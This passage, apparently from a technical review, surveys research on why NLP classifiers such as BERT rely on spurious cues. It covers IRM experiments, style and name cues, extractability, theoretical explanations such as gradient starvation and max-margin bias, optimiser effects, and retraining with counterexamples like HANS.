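IRM does not require anyone to identify the cue, but the cue's strength has to differ between environments. Otherwise the penalty cannot distinguish the cue from the content. Grunenwald and colleagues varied this difference and found that a small one was often enough for IRM to start discarding the cue. Accuracy after the reversal tended to rise as the difference grew. The link between content and label also has to stay the same across environments. Changing class frequencies can break this condition, so Grunenwald and colleagues kept their classes balanced.

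In the nine tests above, IRM scored 7 to 58 points higher than ERM after the reversal and 2 to 12 points lower before it.

### The effect of wrong labels

ERM's lowest scores depend partly on deliberate errors in the training labels. In the tests where the label produces the cue, Grunenwald and colleagues first changed 20% of the training labels so that the content would not predict them too well, then inserted words to match the changed labels. The errors therefore weakened the link between content and label but not between cue and label.

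The researchers also varied the error rate. The table shows percent accuracy after the reversal, averaged over different cue strengths. IRM uses λ = 100.

| Wrong training labels | Amazon, ERM | Amazon, IRM | AG News, ERM | AG News, IRM | IMDB, ERM | IMDB, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2 | 67.6 | 80.7 | 73.3 | 51.6 | 68.5 |
| 10% | 24.8 | 67.1 | 64.5 | 78.2 | 35.0 | 71.6 |
| 20% | 11.2 | 67.2 | 41.0 | 80.2 | 14.9 | 73.3 |
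| 25% | 6.1 | 67.2 | 30.9 | 80.5 | 7.5 | 73.8 |

With correct labels, ERM scored 41% on Amazon rather than 11%, and it did better than IRM on AG News. As label errors became more common, ERM relied more on the cue, while IRM's accuracy hardly changed or rose. This also helps explain why BERT still scored 79% when Dranker and colleagues reversed their tokens on SNLI, where they had added no wrong labels.

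The same runs cast doubt on one of the main results, IRM's gain over ERM for common-cause cues. With these cues, ERM scored higher than IRM at every error rate, on every dataset and with every λ tried. On Amazon with 20% wrong labels, for example, ERM scored 75.2% and IRM 72.3%. The paper nevertheless states that IRM consistently did better. These runs used different cue strengths, which might explain why they disagree with the main results, but for now the gains for common-cause cues are less certain than the others.

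### Gender and actors' names

Inserted words like "sun" have no connection with the task, so Grunenwald and colleagues also tried cues with a meaning of their own. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled by profession and gender. They paired a profession whose biographies are mostly of men with one whose biographies are mostly of women. They selected training examples so that 99% of the people in one environment and 80% in the other had the typical gender for their profession. Nobody in the test set had the typical gender for their profession. The classifier could infer gender from names and pronouns, though it did not receive gender as a separate input.

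Averaged over ten pairs of professions, ERM scored 43.4% on the test and IRM 78.8%. ERM's scores ranged from 8.4% on attorneys and paralegals to 77.3% on rappers and paralegals. It averaged 28.3% on the five pairs with the most similar biographies and 58.4% on the five with the least similar ones. When the biographies give less information about the profession, gender is relatively more useful in training. The association between gender and profession is real, but the researchers set its strength artificially and again changed 25% of the training labels.

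Replacing an actor's name in 5% of the training reviews was enough to change many of a film review classifier's predictions. The new name was usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. After ordinary training, the classifier scored 75.9% on unaltered test reviews, 87.0% when the name matched the sentiment and 57.4% when it conflicted.

With λ = 100, IRM narrowed the range to between 67.1% and 72.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 71.6%. It also overcorrected for Adam Sandler, whose name made the classifier 5 points more accurate when added to a positive review, while adding Morgan Freeman to a negative review still made it 15 points less accurate. These effects partly cancel in an average, which makes the classifier look less sensitive to the names than it is. With λ = 10, IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM overall (74.5% compared with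 73.9%), but misleading names still lowered its accuracy by 15 points.

### IRM with a fully trained network

IRM's advantage over ERM shrinks in more realistic conditions. Dranker and colleagues started with a toy version of NLI in which the premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if they match. An extra letter served as the cue. After the reversal, ERM scored 0% and IRM 100%.

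On SNLI with planted tokens, they trained all of BERT's parameters rather than a single layer. After the reversal, IRM scored 83.5% and ERM scored 79.2%. By the same calculation as before, IRM reduced the gap between aligned and conflicting pairs from 18 points to 11, so BERT still used the planted tokens.

Dranker and colleagues then turned to the natural cues in SNLI and MNLI. To build the environments, they trained a classifier that saw only the cue, such as the SNLI hypothesis. A pair counted as aligned if this classifier was confidently right and as conflicting if it was confidently wrong. They mixed the pairs so that 70% of those affected by the cue were aligned in one environment and 90% in the other. Building environments this way requires knowing roughly what the cue is, which gives up one of IRM's main attractions. Grunenwald and colleagues describe the environments in this experiment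 as MNLI's genres, which does not match this procedure.

On conflicting SNLI pairs, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1%, but on aligned pairs it lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4%. For word overlap in MNLI, IRM raised the average F1 on conflicting pairs from 62.7 to 64.1, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. It did not help on HANS, where both methods got fewer than 6% of the non-entailed pairs right in each part. Some of the remaining errors may not be due to cues, since two of the five annotators disagreed with the majority label on 31% of the conflicting SNLI pairs, compared with 11% of the aligned ones.

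Dranker and colleagues found that IRM worked best when the cue was strong, most examples contained it, and there was a lot of training data. With less data, some runs stayed near chance even on the training set.

Grunenwald and colleagues used strong cues and, in most tests, many wrong labels, which are conditions that favour IRM. They froze the encoder so that ERM and IRM would adjust the same few parameters. They acknowledge that a network with far more adjustable parameters may satisfy IRM's penalty without discarding the cue. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also raises theoretical doubts, showing that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable relationship even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ERM.

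### Style and subject matter as cues

Real cues are often less obvious than a particular word. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of cue in one- to five-star Yelp reviews and in short texts expressing one of four emotions. They inserted "honestly" in none of the one-star training reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, and so on up to all of the five-star ones. The reversed test had the opposite pattern. In other versions they used 15 phrases with the same meaning, or added a sentence saying that the writer was in a certain country or city. They also had Llama 2 70B, a large language model, rewrite texts in a formal or casual style, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway.

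The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent when the cue kept its training pattern and when the pattern was the opposite.

| Cue | Yelp, same | Yelp, reversed | Emotions, same | Emotions, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 63.4 | 36.4 | 91.4 | 20.3 |
| Phrases meaning "honestly" | 63.5 | 44.8 | 91.0 | 50.2 |
| Country or city | 65.0 | 38.1 | 91.5 | 33.7 |
| Formal or casual style | 60.8 | 41.5 | 89.1 | 30.2 |
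| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 60.4 | 33.3 | 73.7 | 18.7 |

The places in the test set did not occur in the training set, so BERT had learned to use the difference between countries and cities rather than a list of names. It also used style, which cannot be identified from any single word. Performance fell more on the emotion data, perhaps because BERT had only 1,619 training texts for it, compared with several thousand for Yelp.

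A third dataset contained beer reviews, and the task was to predict the rating for how the beer feels in the mouth. When the researchers added a passage about the beer's smell with a matching rating, BERT scored 91.2%. Its score fell to 69.5% when the ratings no longer matched.

Weaker cues caused much smaller drops. When Zhou and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of inserting "honestly" in the Yelp training data by 0.8, the drop shrank from 27 points to 9. At full strength, every five-star training review contained the word, so the model could rule out five stars whenever it was missing. At 0.8, a fifth of the five-star reviews lacked the word, so the model could no longer do this.

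The researchers also fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. On the emotion texts, mentions of countries and cities lowered their F1, averaged over the labels, by at most 2 points, compared with 43 for BERT. But the styles of Shakespeare and Hemingway lowered it by 31 to 37 points, compared with 45 for BERT. Larger models did not reliably do better, since Llama 2 13B lost more than the 7B version on both style cues in the Yelp reviews. Three training methods designed to resist misleading cues also failed to solve the problem. One of them, which selects the sentences relevant to the task, almost completely ignored the sentence about the writer's location, but on Yelp it did worse than ordinary BERT when style was the cue.

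When a language model rewrites a text to plant a cue, it may also change the text's meaning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the correct label of a lukewarm review. BERT scored lower on emotion texts in the two authors' styles even before the reversal, which suggests that the rewriting removed some of the evidence of emotion. Losing that evidence would make the style a more useful cue in training.

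### How easily a network can extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that how much a model relies on a cue depends both on the cue's strength and on how easily a classifier can extract it from the pretrained network, compared with the feature that determines the label. They cite a study that recovered information about who did what to whom from BERT with over 90% accuracy, yet fine-tuned BERT still fails on HANS examples that swap the subject and object.

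To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect a feature from a growing number of examples and summed its losses on the next block of examples at each stage. The total, called the minimum description length (MDL), is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's values to somebody who has the texts. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a low MDL, so the ratio MDL(cue) / MDL(target) is high when the target feature is easy to extract relative to the cue.

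In one task, a model had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. The target feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue that the noun just before the verb is singular. At first, half of the 2,000 training sentences had both features and half had neither, so either feature alone predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then added sentences that had the cue but not the target, such as "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman". These made up as much as 50% of the data. The researchers repeated this for 20 pairs of target and cue.

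The easier the target was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to judge nearly all test sentences correctly. The rank correlation between this relative ease and the required share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, models often learned it without any counterexamples.

This qualifies the result of He and colleagues at a cheating rate of 1. When two rules fit the training data perfectly, the data can't show which one is intended, but pretraining can make a network prefer one of them. On SNLI, a label word at the front of the hypothesis is far easier to detect than entailment, so the preference was for the label word. Theoretical work on why training picks up such cues early examines the same preference in simpler models.

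In one experiment, a small network without pretraining classified sequences of ten numbers, and the cue was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples to the cue. When the target was that the first and last numbers were equal, it kept making errors even when a large share of the training data contradicted the cue.

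Lovering and colleagues note that these correlations do not prove that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a network on another task, such as parsing sentences, that makes the target feature easier to extract, and then checking whether the network needs fewer counterexamples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference in models trained with a reward rather than correct labels.

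## Why training favours the cue: theoretical results

In some tasks, a model can't reach the lowest possible training loss without using the cue. In others, it could do so from the content of the text alone, but ordinary training still tends to produce a model that relies on the cue. Theorists have studied both situations, usually with models much simpler than BERT.

### When the best predictor follows the cue

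He and colleagues' factorisation implies that even a model that has learned the training distribution perfectly is wrong about p(y | b), the probability of the label given the cue, once the link between the two changes.

Suppose two labels are equally common. The content points to the correct label in 80% of the training examples and the cue does in 90%, independently of each other given the label. The content then contributes log-odds of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to the label it favours, and the cue contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. When the two agree, the best predictor gives their label a probability of 97%. When they disagree, the log-odds for the cue's label are 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, so the best predictor gives that label a probability of 69% and always chooses it.

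| Predictor | Average training loss | Cue right 90% of the time (as in training) | Cue uninformative | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and cue (best for the training data) | 0.25 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Cue alone | 0.33 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Content alone | 0.50 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The best predictor makes the same choices as the cue-only rule, and the content affects only the predictor's confidence. A model that started with only the content could halve its loss by adding the cue. More data of the same kind or a larger network would not help, because even a perfect learner would fail in the same way.

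When the two signals conflict, the best predictor follows the more reliable one. If the content were right 95% of the time, its log-odds would be 2.94, and the best predictor would follow it in every conflict and score 95% on all three tests.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes an experiment close to this example. A network was trained to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. The digit's colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other. The network scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on test data where the colour matched only 10% of the time. A network trained on grey images scored 73.0%. No rule based on shape and colour could get more than 90% of the training labels right, so the first network must also have memorised some individual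 images.

### Easy tasks and two kinds of skew

In natural language inference, the two sentences usually determine the label, except when annotators disagree. Once the content is known, the cue adds nothing, so the best predictor ignores it. If a trained model still relies on the cue, the reason must be how training selects among the many rules that fit the data.

In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why training favours the cue, using tasks they made as easy as possible. In these tasks, a linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from the content. The cue has only two values and is independent of the content given the label.

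A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. The margin of an example is this sum multiplied by the correct label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the prediction is right and larger when the sum is further from zero on the correct side. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, approaches this classifier if a linear rule can separate the classes and training continues long enough.

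In the simplest such task, the content is a single number equal to the label. Every example is one of four points, two where the cue aligns with the label and two where it conflicts. The max-margin classifier for these points ignores the cue, however strongly it correlates with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues found two properties of real data that the four points lack, and called them geometric skew and statistical skew.

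Geometric skew arises because real examples vary. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the weights a max-margin classifier needed grew with the number of examples, perhaps because larger datasets contain more unusual ones. Classifying all the examples by content alone therefore takes large weights. The classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the cue for the majority of examples, where the cue agrees with the label, and adding only the small content weights needed for the few examples where it conflicts.

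Let R be the size of the content weights needed for the conflicting examples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples. If the cue is +1 or −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√R ≤ w ≤ 1/R − 1

The upper bound forces w towards 0 when conflicting examples are common and R is close to 1, while the lower bound on w approaches 1 when they are rare and R is close to 0. Reversing the cue lowers the margin of an aligned example by 2w. If R is below 1/16, w is above 0.5, so the model misclassifies an aligned example that had a margin of 1 before the reversal.

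Statistical skew affects training that stops after a finite time, even on the four points. Let c and s be what the content and the cue contribute to the margin of an aligned example, and let p be the aligned share. With an exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual one, the average is

e^(−c) [p e^(−s) + (1 − p) e^s]

For any c, the loss is lowest when s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.10 when 90% of the examples are aligned. The content's contribution keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time, so halving the cue's influence relative to the content requires squaring the number of training steps, for example from a thousand to a million. With a cue of size 1, the classifier still gets all four points right during this time, but it could misclassify an example with weaker content.

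Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each image, one with an aligned cue and one with a conflicting cue, then duplicated the aligned copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates change how often an example occurs but not the geometry of the data. With the duplicates, the networks relied more on the cue, both on digits and on small photos. In the easy tasks, a linear classifier did not rely on the cue when both skews were absent. Nearly all the experiments used images, and the theorems cover only linear classifiers.

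### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones. This is consistent with Lovering and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned language models favour features that are easy to extract.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the cue to be learned first. If α is the aligned share of the training data, and β_cue and β_content are the strengths of the two features, the condition is

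β_cue (2α − 1) > β_content

The cue has to be 1.25 times as strong as the content when 90% of examples are aligned, and five times as strong when 60% are. While the condition holds, the network initially gives aligned examples a positive margin and conflicting ones a negative margin on average. The proof uses a linearised network, whose output is approximated as a linear function of the parameters. Fazla and Hashemi illustrate the effect with photos of birds, where the background is the cue.

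Learning the cue first is harmful mainly because the network may not go on to learn the content. One explanation is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, an example's effect on the parameters is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct label. With two labels, this factor starts at about 0.5 and falls to 0.01 once the cue has raised q to 99%. The example then contributes almost nothing to learning other features.

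*Gradient Starvation* formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a linearised network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. It also recalls a thought experiment about a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network could learn chess from the book, but once it has learned to follow the arrows, its loss is near zero, so little error remains to drive further learning.

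If some training examples conflict with the cue, a network that relies on the cue gets them wrong, so they keep a large effect on the parameters. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) argues that this can improve robustness, because the examples that fit the cue contribute less to the gradient as training goes on and the conflicting ones make up a larger share of it. According to the paper, this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in capable models.

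A simple calculation suggests that both accounts are partly right. Suppose a share λ of the examples conflict with the cue, and the network uses only the cue, with confidence that matches the cue's reliability. Each aligned example's push towards the content is then scaled by λ, and each conflicting example's by 1 − λ. Each group contributes λ(1 − λ) in total, so conflicting examples supply half of the push, however rare they are. But when conflicting examples are rare, the total push, 2λ(1 − λ), is much smaller than the initial 0.5.

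| Conflicting share | Total push towards the content | Compared with the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 36% |
| 1% | 0.020 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.0020 | 0.4% |

A network can therefore still learn the content, but it may need far more training when conflicting examples are rare.

To test the starvation account, *Gradient Starvation* added a penalty on large outputs, called spectral decoupling, which keeps the network from becoming very confident based on the cue. On the coloured digits, accuracy after the reversal rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour, since it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4% when the images contained only the colour. But the penalty made it less confident in the colour, so the shape could decide the answer. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test data, so the gain is larger than we should expect in practice. Their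 other experiments also used toy data or images.

### Cross-entropy and unequal margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that simplicity bias describes early training and usually contrasts a linear cue with non-linear content, so it does not explain why a network fails to learn the content later or why it prefers one linear feature to another. They also show that a key assumption in the theory of gradient starvation fails in a simple linear task where models still rely on the cue.

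In that task, each example has 300 features. One equals the label, another is the cue, which matches the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large, and the other 298 are random noise. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, then tested it on data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes over the training data, the classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It scored about 90% on test examples where the cue matched the label and 30% on those where it didn't.

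Training favours the cue because a classifier that relies on it can fit the training examples with smaller weights. Suppose the cue is ten times as large as the content, there are 3,000 noise features, and ten of 1,000 training examples conflict with the cue. A classifier that uses only the content needs a weight of 1 to give every example a margin of 1, so its squared weights add up to 1. A classifier that uses only the cue needs a weight of 0.1 to give the aligned examples the same margin, which adds just 0.01, but the ten conflicting examples then have a margin of −1. It can raise their margin to 1 by memorising their noise, which adds about 4 × 10/3,000, or 0.013, for a total of about 0.023.

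The total is about 0.02, compared with 1 for the content. The noise weights also change the margins of the other examples, but the total is still far below 1 after correcting for this. The max-margin classifier therefore mostly uses the cue and memorises the exceptions. The memorised noise doesn't help on new examples, so the classifier gets most new conflicting examples wrong.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier can depend more on the cue than on the content and get at most half of new conflicting examples right. This happens if the cue conflicts with the label in fewer than a tenth of the training examples, the cue is large enough, and there are enough noise features for the number of conflicting examples. The result can hold even when the classifier has fewer parameters than training examples, so the explanation does not require an oversized model.

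A classifier that uses only the content gives every example in this task the same margin, whereas one that uses the cue gives aligned examples larger margins than conflicting ones. When there are fewer features than examples, a classifier with exactly equal margins must rely on the content alone. The researchers therefore tried four losses that penalise margins above a certain size, including spectral decoupling, whose success they attribute to more equal margins.

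They also tested these losses on text, which few of the other theoretical papers do. On toxic comments from CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 60.1% with ordinary training and 67.8% to 69.9% with the four losses. When they chose the settings without knowing which identities the comments mentioned, it was 60.7% with ordinary training and 65.6% to 67.8% with the four losses.

These gains do not show that unequal margins caused the original problem. The researchers used different settings for toxic and non-toxic comments because toxic ones are less common. Koh and colleagues had already achieved a similar gain on this dataset by only balancing the two labels, so much of the improvement may come from better treatment of the rarer label. The theory also assumes that the content determines the label, but crowd workers often disagree about whether a comment is toxic.

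### An XOR task with a linear cue

The proofs so far concern linear classifiers or linearised networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a non-linear network throughout training. Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

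The network has one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The weights start small and random. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. Every batch is new, so the network can't succeed by memorising examples the way Puli and colleagues' classifier did.

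Training has three stages. In the first, which is very short, each neuron's weight on the cue takes the same sign as its outgoing weight. From then on, every neuron pushes the output towards the label the cue favours.

In the second stage, the cue weights grow exponentially. The XOR part of each neuron also grows in proportion to its size, but its head start is smaller by a factor of about √d, which is 100 for a network with 10,000 inputs. The gradient for the XOR part depends on how often the rest of a neuron's input nearly cancels out, which is rare at first. By the end of this stage, the network's prediction on a typical example is the value of the cue.

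The third stage takes up most of training. Aligned examples have a margin of about +γ and conflicting ones about −γ, where γ depends on the squares of the cue weights. As γ grows, the gradient from aligned examples shrinks roughly as e^(−γ). The cue weights keep growing, though more slowly, and the XOR part almost stops growing because the model already correctly classifies nearly all the examples that could strengthen it.

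LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d increases, accuracy at the end of this training approaches 1 on aligned examples and 0 on conflicting ones. The training lasts about as long as the same network would need to learn XOR without the cue. The theorem does not cover much longer training.

It also requires conflicting examples to become vanishingly rare, with λ falling to zero faster than 1/log d. If λ stays constant instead, the cue weights change at a rate proportional to

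1 − λ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

This reaches zero when the network's confidence in the cue equals the cue's reliability, 1 − λ. If γ overshoots that point, the cue weights shrink, and the XOR part can then grow. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, several neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. Some neurons still encoded the cue, while others encoded the XOR rule.

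The proof for constant λ is preliminary because it covers only a simplified model of one neuron. In that model, the XOR part eventually overtakes the cue, after a time that depends on λ. According to the formula for that time, this takes about five times as long with 1% conflicting examples as with 10%, and about thirty times as long with 0.1% as with 10%.

If training stops early, a network could therefore rely on the cue even though longer training would have corrected this. This may be relevant to BERT, which is fine-tuned for only a few passes over the data, but BERT starts with pretrained features rather than small random weights. The cue in the theoretical model is also present in every example, whereas very few MNLI pairs have full lexical overlap. LaBonte and Muthukumar tested their results only on simulated data of this kind.

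### Learning as compression

The amount of training data matters too, as well as the length of training. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare a learner to somebody who has to send the labels of a dataset to a person who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a model that predicts the labels, and then only has to send corrections. A complicated model takes more bits to describe but leaves fewer bits of corrections. For N examples, the learner should choose the model with the lowest value of

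(bits to describe the model) + N × (excess bits per label)

The excess is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label, compared with the best possible predictor. Only this part of the total grows with the amount of data.

Suppose a cue-based model takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per label, while a content-based model takes 1,000 bits and has an excess of 0.05. For N training examples, the totals are equal when 100 + 0.30N = 1,000 + 0.05N, which gives N = 3,600. The cue-based model has the smaller total below 3,600 examples, and the content-based model does above it. If the cue were more reliable and its model had an excess of only 0.10 bits, the totals would be equal at 18,000 examples.

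More data does not always favour the content, however. If the training data comes from several sources, a complex model could work out which source an example comes from and then use whatever cues are reliable there. BERT can often tell which annotator wrote a question, for example, and could combine that with the annotator's habits. Suppose such a model costs 5,000 bits and has an excess of 0.01 bits per label:

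| Training examples | Cue | Content | Content and source-specific cues | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 5,010 | Cue |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 5,100 | Content |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Tie |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,000 | 15,000 | Source-specific cues |

Here the content-based model is the best choice only between 3,600 and 100,000 examples. Above 100,000, the complex model's small gain in accuracy on each label outweighs its added complexity, but that model may fail on text from a new source. In other cases, the content-based model is never the best choice. In the example with 80% and 90% reliability, using the content alone takes 0.36 more bits per label than using both signals, so with enough data the learner will always select a model that includes the cue.

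To estimate how complex a model is, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up their extra loss on examples they had not yet seen. By this measure, a model is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, which is close to how Lovering and colleagues measured extractability. They then tested the theory on handwritten digits with two kinds of cue, a colour and a small watermark. The watermark predicted the label well, but using it required learning many separate patterns.

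As the theory predicts, networks switched from colour to shape as the amount of data grew, and in the other set-up they switched from shape to the watermark. Across different settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, probably because a network can use two features at the same time. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their theory compares models using entirely separate features, whereas real features often interact and are only partly predictive.

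None of these studies tested the predicted switching points on text, but *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* measured a related quantity, description length, in six sentiment tasks with GPT-2. The cue's description length ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the target feature, so a cue in text is not always the simpler feature.

Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network has already learned much of what the content-based model needs, so it can switch from the cue to the content with less labelled data. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) proposes a more specific mechanism for models such as BERT. Because pretraining hides words at random, the network learns to infer a hidden cue word from its context. Its representation of the cue therefore includes information from the context, some of which predicts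 the label more robustly. Either mechanism could help explain why RoBERTa does better than BERT on HANS, though neither predicts the size of the difference.

### The choice of optimiser

Much of this theory assumes plain gradient descent or SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that Adam gave better worst-group accuracy than SGD on several datasets, including one in which negation words often appear in examples labelled contradiction. The paper attributes this to Adam learning a wider range of features.

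A network can learn the content without using it. In the same study, a network trained with Adam scored 14% on the worst group for images that combine a simple cue with a more complex object, but accuracy rose to 85% when the researchers decoded the content from the network's internal features. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) used similar images and found that networks trained with Adam or two newer optimisers, Shampoo and Muon, all learned the content much better than those trained with SGD. Shampoo and Muon also gave higher worst-group accuracy than SGD.

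Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that the advantage can be reversed. Muon, an optimizer used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, adjusts each update so that all its main directions have equal size. In a simple linear network, SGD learns strong features before weak ones, whereas a simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed.

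The researchers added a pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the digit. They trained networks on these images with SGD or Muon and measured the highest accuracy each network reached, at any point in training, on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better, because the digit's shape was the stronger feature and SGD learned it first. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because SGD concentrated on the pixel. An optimiser that learns strong features first therefore helps when the content is stronger than the cue and hurts when the content is weaker. The experiment used only digits. A developer would also need test data without the cue to know when to stop training.

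An optimiser's settings can matter as much as the choice of optimiser. Puli and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photos of celebrities, with gender as the cue. Changing the learning rate and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. With their best settings, ordinary training reached 72.8%, compared with 81.4% for spectral decoupling. *Gradient Starvation* had reported 40.4% for ordinary training and 83.2% for spectral decoupling on the same task. The papers differ mainly in the score for ordinary training, so a large gain over it may partly reflect a poorly tuned baseline.

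## Retraining on changed data

If a link between a cue and the label in the training data causes a model's failures, weakening that link should reduce them and strengthening it should increase them. Researchers can test this by changing the data and retraining the same model.

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) describes further evidence that counterexamples in the training data help a model when a surface cue misleads. Only 247 of the Quora question pairs use the same words to ask different things, and these are the dataset's main evidence against treating shared words as a sign of a paraphrase. BERT, trained on the Quora pairs together with related datasets, scored 45.9% on PAWS, where shared words usually mislead. Removing the Quora counterexamples lowered this score by 7.7 points, while removing random Quora pairs lowered it by 1.6.

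### Adding pairs like those in HANS

McCoy and colleagues weakened the link between surface cues and labels by adding 30,000 pairs to MNLI. The new pairs used the same 30 sentence types as HANS but none of its examples. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, and its MNLI accuracy fell from 72% to 66%.

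BERT could have reached 100% by learning that shared words do not guarantee entailment, or by learning which label goes with each of the 30 types. To find out which, the researchers trained it five more times, each time leaving six types out of the added data and testing on those six. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of these types, with averages calculated from the published results.

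| Sentence type left out | Correct label | MNLI only | MNLI plus other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Not entailed | 0 | 100 |
| Clause after a word like "probably" | Not entailed | 8 | 84 |
| Clause after a word like "certainly" | Entailed | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after "if" or "unless" | Not entailed | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after a word like "because" | Entailed | 100 | 3 |
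| Passive, hypothesis reverses the roles | Not entailed | 0 | 0 |
| Passive, hypothesis keeps the roles | Entailed | 100 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 types | Not entailed | 12 | 56 |
| Average of all 15 types | Entailed | 97 | 73 |

BERT's overall accuracy on example types left out of the added training data rose only from 55% to 64%. The model became much less likely to predict entailment, but only slightly better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment. Before the extra training, it could partly distinguish "if" from "because", but afterwards it labeled almost every clause introduced by either word as not entailed.

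The results on passives are the clearest sign that BERT learned templates. When all the added passives had the same label, whether entailed or non-entailed, BERT gave that label to every passive that should have had the other. The results on adverbs are the best evidence that BERT also learned something broader, since it distinguished "probably" from "certainly" without any added examples of either kind.

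McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal being nastier than another implies the reverse. The added training pairs raised its accuracy on non-entailed comparisons from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The researchers suggest that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

The gains on HANS can't be attributed to the changed correlation alone, because the added pairs also train the model on sentence structures that are rare in MNLI. The talk by He compares HANS with high-overlap pairs from MNLI. After ordinary training, BERT got 82.5% of the non-entailed pairs from MNLI right but only 12.9% of those from HANS. Unfamiliar structures may therefore explain much of BERT's failure on HANS.

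In *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, Zhou and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem by adding between 500 and 50,000 copies of counterexamples already in MNLI, such as pairs with a negation word that are not contradictions. This reduced their models' reliance on negation and word overlap but did not eliminate it. The method also requires knowing the cue in advance, and Zhou and Bansal point out that many other words are similarly linked to a label, such as "also" to neutral.

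### Asking people to flip the label

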